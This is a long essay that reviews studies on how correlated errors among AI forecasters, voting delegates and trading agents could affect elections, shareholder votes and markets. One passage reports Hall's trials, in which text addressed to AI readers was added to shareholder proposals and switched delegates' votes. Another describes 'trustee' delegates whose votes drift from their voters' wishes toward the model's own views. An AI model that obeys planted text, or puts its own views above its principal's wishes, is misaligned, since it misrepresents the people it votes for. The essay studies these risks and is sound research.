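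In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave for 568 real forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome shifts both errors equally. The 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models share particular misjudgements. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, not from the same questions.

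The table also includes a sorting task from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). Larger panels have more effective votes at the same correlation, so the last column gives the maximum number of effective votes possible with any number of equally correlated models.

| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
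| Kohli | 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents, different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 different models | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 different models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Combining different models can still improve forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that five forecasts on a question worked best when spread over four models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven fitted a weight for each model on older questions, then tested the weighted combination on 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended. The combination beat every individual model, but the models remained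 less accurate than the market, and an election can't weight ballots by a model's record as Douven weighted forecasts.

### Three models and 24 stocks

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tracked live investment calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. From February to November 2026, Zhang's system asked the three models each day about a list of large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, which grew to 24. A Buy counted as correct if the stock rose over roughly the next month, and a Sell if it fell.

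When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and in 95.6% of cases after the market had fallen over the previous month. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

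The 0.96 correlation mostly measures the models' shared optimism rather than a tendency to misread companies in the same way. If three models all recommend a stock, they are right together when it rises and wrong together when it falls, whatever their reasons. Three programs that always recommended buying, without using any data, would have a correlation of 1. Only disagreements can lower the correlation, and these were rare. Zhang sorted 161 of the scored cases by the state of the market, and the models disagreed on three of them.

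Zhang also proves that as a shared bias towards buying grows, the accuracy of unanimous Buys approaches the share of stocks that would have risen anyway. The three models had not quite reached that point. In calm markets, their unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all stock-days in the ledger were followed by a rise. That gap is based on 97 calls, and part of it may be due to the stocks' riskiness rather than skill in choosing them.

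Zhang's count hides some disagreement because it doesn't treat a Hold as a call. All three models made a call on the same stock and day only 189 times, although Claude alone made 1,109 calls. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls, and most of those Sells must have come when Claude or Gemini made no call. If DeepSeek recommends selling and Claude recommends holding, their customers will act differently, but the 97% figure excludes that case.

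The sample is also narrow. One author chose the stocks, added to the list during the study and ran the system, and the period included only one sharp sell-off. Still, the 97% matters more than the 0.96 for correlated trading, because it suggests that customers who ask different models about the same popular technology stock will often get the same advice.

### Agents that read one another's answers

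The models in Zhang's ledger never saw each other's calls, but personal delegates might, if they exchange messages or read posts that other agents have written. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested how such contact affects three copies of the same model. In the debate condition, each copy read the others' answers and could revise its own over repeated rounds. In the reflection condition, each copy had the same number of rounds but saw only its own earlier answer.

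On questions where the three copies of a model initially disagreed, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Selecting questions with initial disagreement makes the copies look unusually independent at the start, so the comparison with reflection is more informative than the fall in independence over time.

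The copies sometimes converged on a wrong answer. In the main three-round test, debate improved on a simple vote over the copies' first answers by 1.2 points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection. When a group went from a two-to-one split to unanimity, it usually adopted the initial majority's answer, and this was also the most common source of unanimous errors.

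Batra and colleagues also interrupted copies that were about to change their answers. In one model, 65% of the changes made in debate were already fixed after the copy had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning, compared with 22% in reflection. The arguments such an agent then writes may add little to the decision, so a reader who treats them as new support may be counting the same opinion twice. The experiment used small models of 8 to 10 billion parameters and a single form of debate, so it is better evidence that contact reduces independence than of how large the effect would be among larger models from different companies.

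### Six models that disagreed about the news

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *When Machines Disagree*. They gave models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral 133,867 news headlines from 2023 and 2024 about 3,895 US stocks. Each model received the same prompt, with randomness turned off. For the next day, week and month, it labelled the likely effect on the share price as good, bad or unknown, and scored it from 0 to 100.

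The models agreed fairly well about the next day and much less about the next week. With the labels coded 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation of the six labels averaged 0.30 for the next day and 0.71 for the next week. For comparison, three models that chose good, good and unknown would have a standard deviation of 0.58, and three that chose good, unknown and bad would have one of 1. The average standard deviation was between 12% and 39% of the mean label, depending on the horizon, but those percentages are hard to interpret because of how the labels are coded.

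One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing deal. Four models rated the news good for the share price the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it bad. For the next month, OpenAI's and Google's ratings changed to good, Mistral's changed to bad, and the other three models' changed to unknown. The model on Microsoft's service also came from OpenAI, but its ratings differed from those of OpenAI's own model for both periods.

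Cheng and colleagues compared the models' written explanations for the headlines on which the models disagreed most. Models that chose different labels also tended to identify different causes and effects, so the disagreement was not just noise.

Several differences between the studies could explain why these models disagreed and Zhang's almost never did. Cheng and colleagues counted "unknown" as an answer, while Zhang dropped Hold answers. Their headlines included much bad and ambiguous news about thousands of companies, whereas a question about a large technology stock has an easy default answer. Cheng and colleagues also used older models. If models grow more alike as they improve, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, today's models might disagree less about the same headlines.

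The studies also measure different things. If one model gives a headline 65 out of 100 and another gives it 85, their scores are 20 points apart, but both predict that the price will rise, and both are wrong if it falls. Models can therefore differ widely on the strength of a signal and still make highly correlated errors about its direction. Converting the spread that Cheng and colleagues report into an effective number of voters would require checking each model's predictions against the same later returns.

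### Identical prompts and personal delegates

Nearly all these experiments give every model the same question, information and instructions. This is the right way to compare models, but it removes much of what would make personal delegates differ. A retired teacher's delegate and a student's delegate would have different information about their principals, manage different portfolios and plan for different time horizons.

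Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter. When a single model labelled the same headline for three horizons, its labels had an average standard deviation of 0.63, about twice the spread between providers' labels for the next day. Two customers of the same company who invest over different periods might therefore get more varied advice than two customers of rival companies who both trade for the next day. The prompt may have exaggerated this variation by requesting all three labels in one table, which encouraged the model to give different answers.

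Begin and colleagues also gave their ten copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so the ten together were worth about 2 independent forecasters instead of about 1.6. This gain was nearly as large as the one from mixing models, and accuracy did not fall. Kohli's rewordings changed almost nothing, so different wording alone is probably not enough. Many customers may also keep the default settings or type the same popular theme, which would bring their delegates' prompts close to the identical ones used in the laboratory.

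Correlations measured with identical prompts probably overstate how often personal delegates will act alike, but they may better predict how often delegates will be wrong about the same fact. Delegates whose principals want different things can still rely on the same mistaken estimate from one model, as in the flood-barrier vote.

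## Experiments in which AI models cast people's votes

Several research groups have given models descriptions of individual voters, rather than the same prompt each time, and compared the models' ballots with the voters' own. If the descriptions capture enough of what each person wants, delegates running on the same model should disagree with each other about as much as the people they represent do.

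In *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 stood in for 180 Zurich students who had divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects in an online experiment. The models' choices depended partly on the voting method and on the order in which the projects appeared. Telling the models about each student's district, interests and priorities reduced some of these biases. Randomness settings that made the models' ballots more varied also made them match the students' ballots less well.

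### Simulated voters in US elections and a Swiss town

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) ran a much larger experiment, which appeared in its final form as *Generative AI voting* (2026). It covers more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 "real-world voting elections". These are simulation runs based on three US presidential elections and one budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, and each run combines a model, a ballot format, a type of voter description and a counting rule. The simulated voters represent roughly 20,000 real people, most of them simulated by several models.

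The US data came from surveys of voters in 2012, 2016 and 2020. In Aarau, 3,314 residents first voted on five hypothetical projects in a survey. In the real vote, each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects, and 505 of these voters had given enough information for the models to imitate them. The descriptions of voters included age, education and political views. In Aarau, they also included the kinds of project each person favored and whom they wanted the money to help.

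Majumdar and colleagues compared two ballots by checking, for every pair of options, whether the same option was ahead on both. AI ballots matched human ones 84.5% of the time in the US elections, 28% in the Aarau survey and 5.7% in the real Aarau vote.

Chance matches become rarer as the number of options grows. A random ballot approving two of five projects would match 30% of the preferences in a human ballot, and one approving three of 33 would match about 9%. The comparison is rough because the averages cover several ballot formats, but it suggests that the AI ballots in Aarau were hardly closer to the residents' ballots than random ones would have been. The descriptions in the US experiment included party and ideology, which already predict most Americans' votes, so that result is less impressive than it looks. A conventional neural network given the same traits did slightly better than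 the language models.

Removing a person's project preferences from the description lowered the match by 18.1%, the largest drop, while removing their political interests lowered it by only 3.5%. Knowing that someone is a moderate conservative, for example, does little to help a delegate predict whether they want a playground.

The models also made more errors for some groups of voters than for others. In the US data, matches were better for voters with left-wing profiles and worse for white voters. In Aarau, the models did better for people who favored families, public space or the environment, and worse for those who wanted to support the elderly. Errors concentrated among voters on one side can reverse a close majority.

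The ballot format changed the models' answers. People's choices agreed 97.1% of the time across different formats, such as naming one favorite or distributing points, while the models' choices agreed only 71% to 76% of the time. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model, partly because it picked from a limited set of projects no matter whom it was representing.

### How the counting rule absorbed the errors

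The AI models matched people's winning projects much more closely than they matched people's individual ballots, especially under counting rules meant to represent voters proportionally. The standard rule in such votes funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and lets each person's share go only to projects they voted for. A project wins if its supporters' shares can cover its cost.

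Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the AI and human outcomes matched 69.9% of the time on average. Majumdar and colleagues report this as 31.6% higher than under the standard rule. Equal shares elects more projects, which makes overlap more likely, but the advantage was still 22.8% when they compared equal numbers of winners.

They conclude that fair counting rules make collective choices resilient to AI errors. But the outcomes may be resilient because they depend little on the ballots. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, removing 80% of the voters left 84% of the winners unchanged. A small group of real voters could therefore reproduce most of the result without any AI, so the match between outcomes is weak evidence that each delegate represented its principal.

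The experiment makes a better case for delegates that represent people who would otherwise stay at home. Majumdar and colleagues identified voters with low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions, removed their ballots and then added AI ballots for some of them. They measured the share of the lost agreement with the full human result that the AI ballots restored:

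(match with AI ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

Recovery under equal shares was up to 50% higher when 94 AI ballots stood in for 126 voters with low engagement than when the AI represented randomly chosen absentees. The ballots for low-engagement voters mostly restored winning projects that had dropped out, while those for random absentees more often removed projects that had won by accident.

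However, these "likely abstainers" had all voted, and the 252 people in this test had also completed surveys before and after the vote. They were the least engaged members of an unusually engaged group. A delegate would have far less information about someone who ignores both the ballot and the survey.

### Mirroring voters or serving their interests

An AI with a full description of the person it represents must still decide whether to vote as that person wishes or use its own judgement about what is good for them. Political theorists call a representative who does the first a delegate and one who does the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on the same voter profiles.

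GPT-4o wrote 100 biographies of varied, fictional Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of these people on ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. Each policy also appeared with its wording reversed. Under the first instruction, the model predicted how the person would vote. Under the second, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote.

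In one version of the trustee instruction, the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The experimenters then added up the scores, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The vote went to the option with the higher total. When α is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A second version used a weighted combination of just two scores, one short-term and one long-term.

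Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in the prompt. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched this default view. The rows for groups of voters show averages across the four models.

| Votes cast by, or for | Mirroring the voter | Serving long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
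| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models' defaults leaned liberal, so the trustee instruction changed Republicans' votes most. It cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 73 percentage points to 24, although the models had the same information about each person. On average, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The instruction didn't always move votes toward a model's default, and Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage moved slightly away from it.

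The argument for trustees is that people may vote against their own interests when they lack information. On the subjects with expert agreement, the trustee instruction generally moved votes towards the experts' position, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default views matched the experts' on all five subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the models were reasoning from evidence about each voter's welfare or simply returning to their own views.

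The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the mirrored votes were faithful or ask the voters which instruction they preferred. The experiment does show that one change in the instructions can remove much of the diversity that personal descriptions provide. A provider could make that change for all its users at once, perhaps in a sincere attempt to serve them better.

### Estimating the views of people nobody asked

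Individual errors matter less if the goal is to estimate what a group wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studied 267 Brazilians who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential campaign. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The study, which Gudiño-Rosero first published with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024, trained six language models on some participants' choices and descriptions, then used them to predict other participants' choices.

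The best model predicted 77% of individual choices correctly, and the next three about 70%. In most comparisons they were more accurate than assuming that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side of politics. All six models predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and graduates' choices better than non-graduates'.

Gudiño-Rosero then measured how often each policy won its comparisons among all 267 participants, and how closely a sample reproduced those rates. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, explained around 30% of the variation in them. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The method was useful mainly for samples below about 30%, because larger samples already reflected the group well.

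Filling in missing answers for people already in the sample worked even better, probably because the model could use their earlier choices as well as their age, education and politics. The majority prediction of the six models was no better than the prediction of one of them, as would be expected if they tend to make the same mistakes.

These results support using AI to improve a small survey, at least for estimating the views of these volunteers, who were not a representative sample of Brazil. They don't support replacing a vote in which everyone can take part. A model that is right about 70% of the time can give a good overall estimate, but if it voted on people's behalf, it would get about three in ten of their choices wrong.

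### One model for a fund's investors

People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Some managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their preferences from questionnaires and written answers.

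Each representative would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal. The fund would then weight each probability by the investor's share of the money and add up the results. In the simplest version, every representative uses the same model, and their votes differ only because each has different information about its investor.

The effect of the model's errors would depend on how the votes are counted and cast. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. If the model gives every investor a 45% chance of supporting a proposal, estimated support is 45% without rounding and zero with it. They also leave open whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. If an error shared across the predictions cuts estimated support from 52% to 48%, a fund that splits its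 votes changes 4% of them, while one that follows the majority reverses all of them.

Fulay and colleagues also suggest that representatives could eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. This resembles the trustee instruction and could have the same effect on voters whose views differ from the model's default. They present a design and a plan for testing it, but report no votes by real investors.

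### Habermolt's agents and their absent users

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss questions for real users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. On a schedule the user sets, it can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank statements that the group might adopt. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions, according to *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026).

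Opinions within a discussion were more alike in meaning, on average, when agents wrote them from their notes alone than when they wrote them after an interview on the specific topic. Average similarity was 0.745 from notes alone and 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users.

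Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users connected from outside the site presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike, at 0.747. This fits the evidence that models from different companies share many of their errors, and it suggests that asking the principal about the issue at hand increases diversity more than switching providers does.

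The evidence is thin, though. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from notes, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. Similar wording also doesn't prove that people with different opinions ended up on the same side.

Users could correct anything their agents wrote, and a weekly email pointed them to an action that might have misrepresented them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose opinions came from agents hosted on the site ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes affected its future opinions but not those it had already given in other discussions. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a later essay by Low and Duys, argues that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the firm that built its model instead of its user. Users may have made few corrections partly because the discussions decided nothing that would affect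 them.

### Chatbot advice before the Dutch election

The Netherlands held a parliamentary election on 29 October 2025. Eight days earlier, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote. It had compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters' views to parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) identified the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok.

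Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, notes that the chatbots often recommended these parties whether or not they matched the preferences the user had expressed.

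Fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time, and polls gave these two about 20% and 16% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). If one voter in ten had followed the chatbots' advice, and those voters would otherwise have split as the polls suggested, the two parties together would have gained about two percentage points, or roughly three of the 150 seats. That is enough to matter in coalition negotiations. This assumes that real users would have received the same mix of advice as the testers did.

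Few people planned to ask chatbots for election advice, and those who did ask could still ignore the answer. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for such advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people.

TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reported that the authority attributed the problem to the way chatbots work. The authority did not accuse the companies of favoring these parties. An accidental bias has the same effect on an election result as a deliberate one. The test used chatbots from 2025, and newer models may do better, but a voter can't tell from a single plausible recommendation whether most other users are getting the same one.

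### Organisations that vote by token

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups whose members usually vote with digital tokens on matters such as how to spend a shared fund. They are a natural place to try AI delegates because members already vote through software and may face many proposals each month. Votes are generally weighted by tokens held, so a delegate's mistake matters more when it votes on behalf of a large holder.

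The political scientist Andrew Hall mentions in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for DAOs. The delegates have no voting record yet, so the project shows interest in the idea but not whether they would be faithful to their principals or vote differently from one another. A useful trial would publish each delegate's votes, the model it ran on, and how often its principal overruled it.

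### Proposals written for AI readers

Hall also built two AI voters for shareholder meetings. The first, a personal delegate, ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and worked from a summary of Hall's views on how companies should be run. Hall tried it on one deliberately difficult case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given. This is encouraging, but one proposal can't show how often the delegate would agree with Hall.

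The second followed the principles of ISS, a leading proxy adviser, and ran on an older model, Sonnet 4. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Hall adjusted the instructions to reach that rate, apparently using the same 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones might be lower. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to a wider group, noticeably changed the rate. Whoever writes the instructions for a widely used delegate therefore has some control over how it votes.

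High agreement with ISS shows that a model can imitate an adviser cheaply, but such a delegate adds no independent judgement to the vote.

Hall then added text aimed at the AI reader to the proposals, leaving the request to the company unchanged. The personal delegate switched from no to yes. The ISS-style adviser was harder to sway than a model without its detailed principles, but it also reversed its vote on one proposal. These were a few informal trials, and some of the added text would look out of place in a real filing, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

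A misleading passage in a proposal convinces some human readers and puts others off. If many delegates run on one model, the same passage could change all their votes at once, even those of delegates that had correctly learned what their principals wanted. Hall expects campaigns to start testing draft wording on the major models, much as they now use focus groups. If three AI systems controlled most shareholder votes, a campaigner could privately test thousands of versions on them and submit the one that worked best.

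## Laboratory and simulated markets with AI traders

A trade moves the price that the next trader sees, unlike a delegate's vote, which leaves the next delegate's ballot paper unchanged. Tests that put one fixed question to many models miss this price feedback, so several research groups have built small markets and let AI models trade in them.

Three of these experiments appear to conflict. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI traders copied one another less than finance professionals did. More capable models trade more alike, according to Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and misleading commentary can turn them all against the correct price at once. And a single false headline was enough to crash the simulated market that Wang and Saxena (2026) built for *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

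Much of the conflict comes from what each experiment lets its agents know.

| | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' information | A separate private signal for each | The same prices and commentary for all | The same prices and headline for all |
| What moves the price | A formula that infers information from each trade | Net orders, in fixed proportion | Net orders, partly offset by bargain hunters |
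| Main measure | How often agents ignore their own signal | How far the price strays from true value | How far the price falls |
| Comparison | Finance professionals | Traders who buy and sell at random | The same market without AI agents |

### A game with private signals

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy what others have done. It is one form of information cascade, in which traders act the same way regardless of their private information.

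In the game that Hansen and Lee used, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Eight traders take one turn each, in random order, and can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone also sees the price and the earlier trades. Traders state in advance what they would do after white and after blue, which shows whether the signal affects their decision.

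Suppose the price stays at 50 throughout. If the first two traders buy, the third can infer that both probably saw white. A blue signal cancels only one of those, so even a third trader who sees blue should value the asset at about 70 and buy. The fourth trader learns nothing from that purchase, since the third would have bought anyway, and is therefore in the same position as the third. The same is true of each later trader, so the last six signals never affect a trade. The first two traders are both wrong 9% of the time, and everyone after them then makes the same mistake.

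A price that responds to trades can prevent this. In the first version of the experiment, a market maker raises the price to 70 after one purchase and to about 84 after two. A third trader who sees blue still values the asset at 70, but now has reason to sell because the price is higher than that.

In the second version, the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance of any news, so it treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. Two purchases raise the price to only about 58 under the paper's pricing formula. A trader who knows there is news values the asset at about 69 even after a blue signal, and so can profit by copying the earlier buyers.

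In 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published results from a trading game played by 32 professionals from London financial institutions. Hansen and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, gave nearly the same instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. All eight traders in each of their games were copies of one model.

| Planned action | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
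|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee summarize the third row as cascades in 0–9% of AI decisions and about 20% of human decisions, although the human figure in the second version is 12%. In every case counted in the AI's 9%, the agent traded against the crowd rather than herding.

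This may be because, according to their written reasons, the agents valued the asset from their own signal alone in nearly two thirds of decisions, at 70 after a white signal or 30 after a blue one, and ignored what earlier trades implied. One agent with a blue signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, when its signal and the information already reflected in the price together implied a value of about 7.

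Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow one's own signal, but in the second version herding was the more profitable choice in 37% of the AI agents' decisions, and the agents never chose it. When Hansen and Lee told the agents in each case whether herding would be more profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The low rate of herding therefore applies to models without trading guidance. A delegate tuned for profit might behave differently, and all four models are now old.

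### Newer models that follow the crowd

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result outside finance. The researchers adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one. Agents running on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each agent had a made-up age, background and taste in music. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

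When the agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from what the same model chose independently. When songs appeared in random order, this shift was on average about nine times as large as among people, and when the most popular songs came first, it was four times as large. People's choices later moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, while the agents' choices showed no consistent correction.

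More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted by popularity. The comparison with humans is loose because people listened to and downloaded real recordings, while the agents read AI-written lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say they would need a matched experiment with people to rule out these differences as the explanation.

Songs also don't become more expensive as they become popular, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50 in their game, the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. A likelier reason is that their agents had a precise private signal with a stated accuracy, while the music agents had vague tastes and 48 titles to choose from. A delegate picking a few shares out of thousands seems closer to the music agents.

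Telling a model to follow the crowd doesn't reliably make it do so. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave half the agents in a simulated stock market a disposition to follow the majority's trading style. Agents using a Qwen model switched to the popular style on weaker evidence, but the instruction made little consistent difference for other models. Simulations that use such models to play human investors may therefore produce too few bubbles.

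### Acting alike without copying

AI traders that rarely herd could still make highly correlated trades. In Hansen and Lee's game, the computer draws each agent's signal separately, so the signals are independent by design. Suppose instead that all eight agents received the same white signal from one news service, and each treated it as private. If each followed it, all eight would buy. Their trades would be perfectly correlated, but the measured rate of herding would be zero because no agent would have ignored its own information.

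The price would also be misleading. A market maker who mistook the eight purchases for eight separate signals would raise the price to 99.9, but the evidence would justify only 70, since the asset would still be worthless 30% of the time.

One of Hansen and Lee's variations shows how a shared model can have a similar effect even when the signals differ. They made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good. All the agents made this mistake without needing to see one another's trades. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so the problem may fade as models improve. Hansen and Lee say they left the effects of many traders sharing a model for other research.

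In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested how a better model's advantage changes as more traders adopt it. In their game, 11 players each chose side A or B without knowing the others' choices, and those on the less crowded side won. Players knew which side had won recent rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Suppose the weaker players lean towards one side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. The stronger players detect the lean and choose the other side with probability q. In a large group, the stronger players' side stays the less crowded one only while their share of all players is below

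f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f* is 25%. Above that share, the stronger players lose to the weaker ones because too many of them pick the same side while trying to avoid the crowd.

In the experiment, a single copy of the stronger model had a small and uncertain advantage. Two or three copies had none, and six did worse than the weaker players. Chong and colleagues call this herding, but the copies could not see one another's current choices, so it was correlated action. Giving each player a private random number did not restore the advantage, because few players used it. This was a pilot with one pair of models. A control rule that ignored the crowd also produced the same shift from advantage to disadvantage, which makes it doubtful that the stronger model was detecting which way the crowd was leaning.

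### The part of a trade that adding traders cannot cancel

Ross and colleagues split each trade into a corrective part and a residual. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, and pushes the price towards that value. The residual is the rest of the trade. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and an agent typically buys 1.5 shares for each dollar of the gap. Its corrective trade is 30 shares. If it buys 34, perhaps because the price has been rising, the residual is 4 shares.

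Uncorrelated residuals mostly cancel out as more agents join. But if the residuals have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ². Ross and colleagues call this minimum a risk floor, and it has the same cause as the limit on the effective number of voters.

To estimate how far averaging across models could reduce residual variance, researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap, recent price movement, volatility and analysts' opinions. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for the average of any number of models. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' residuals, so a crowd of such models would reduce residual variance no more than about two independent traders would.

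The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and shared mistakes in multiple-choice tests, although coming from the same company also mattered there.

The reported significance overstates how certain the relationship is. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Besides errors, the residual includes any response to volatility or analysts' opinions, even a sensible one, so better models may correlate more partly because they interpret the same evidence correctly.

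### Better prices until the commentary misleads everyone

Ross and colleagues next put Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model into separate simulated markets, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Each market ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The agents saw recent prices, their own holdings and an imprecise estimate of the true value.

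For all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced random traders. With only AI agents trading, the average tracking error (the distance between price and value) was between 1.3 and 2.1. The models that placed larger orders for a given gap had smaller errors. Correlated trading helped here because the agents were acting together on good information. But they had almost been told the true value, and they were compared with traders who had no information, so the result doesn't show that AI agents would improve on a market of human investors.

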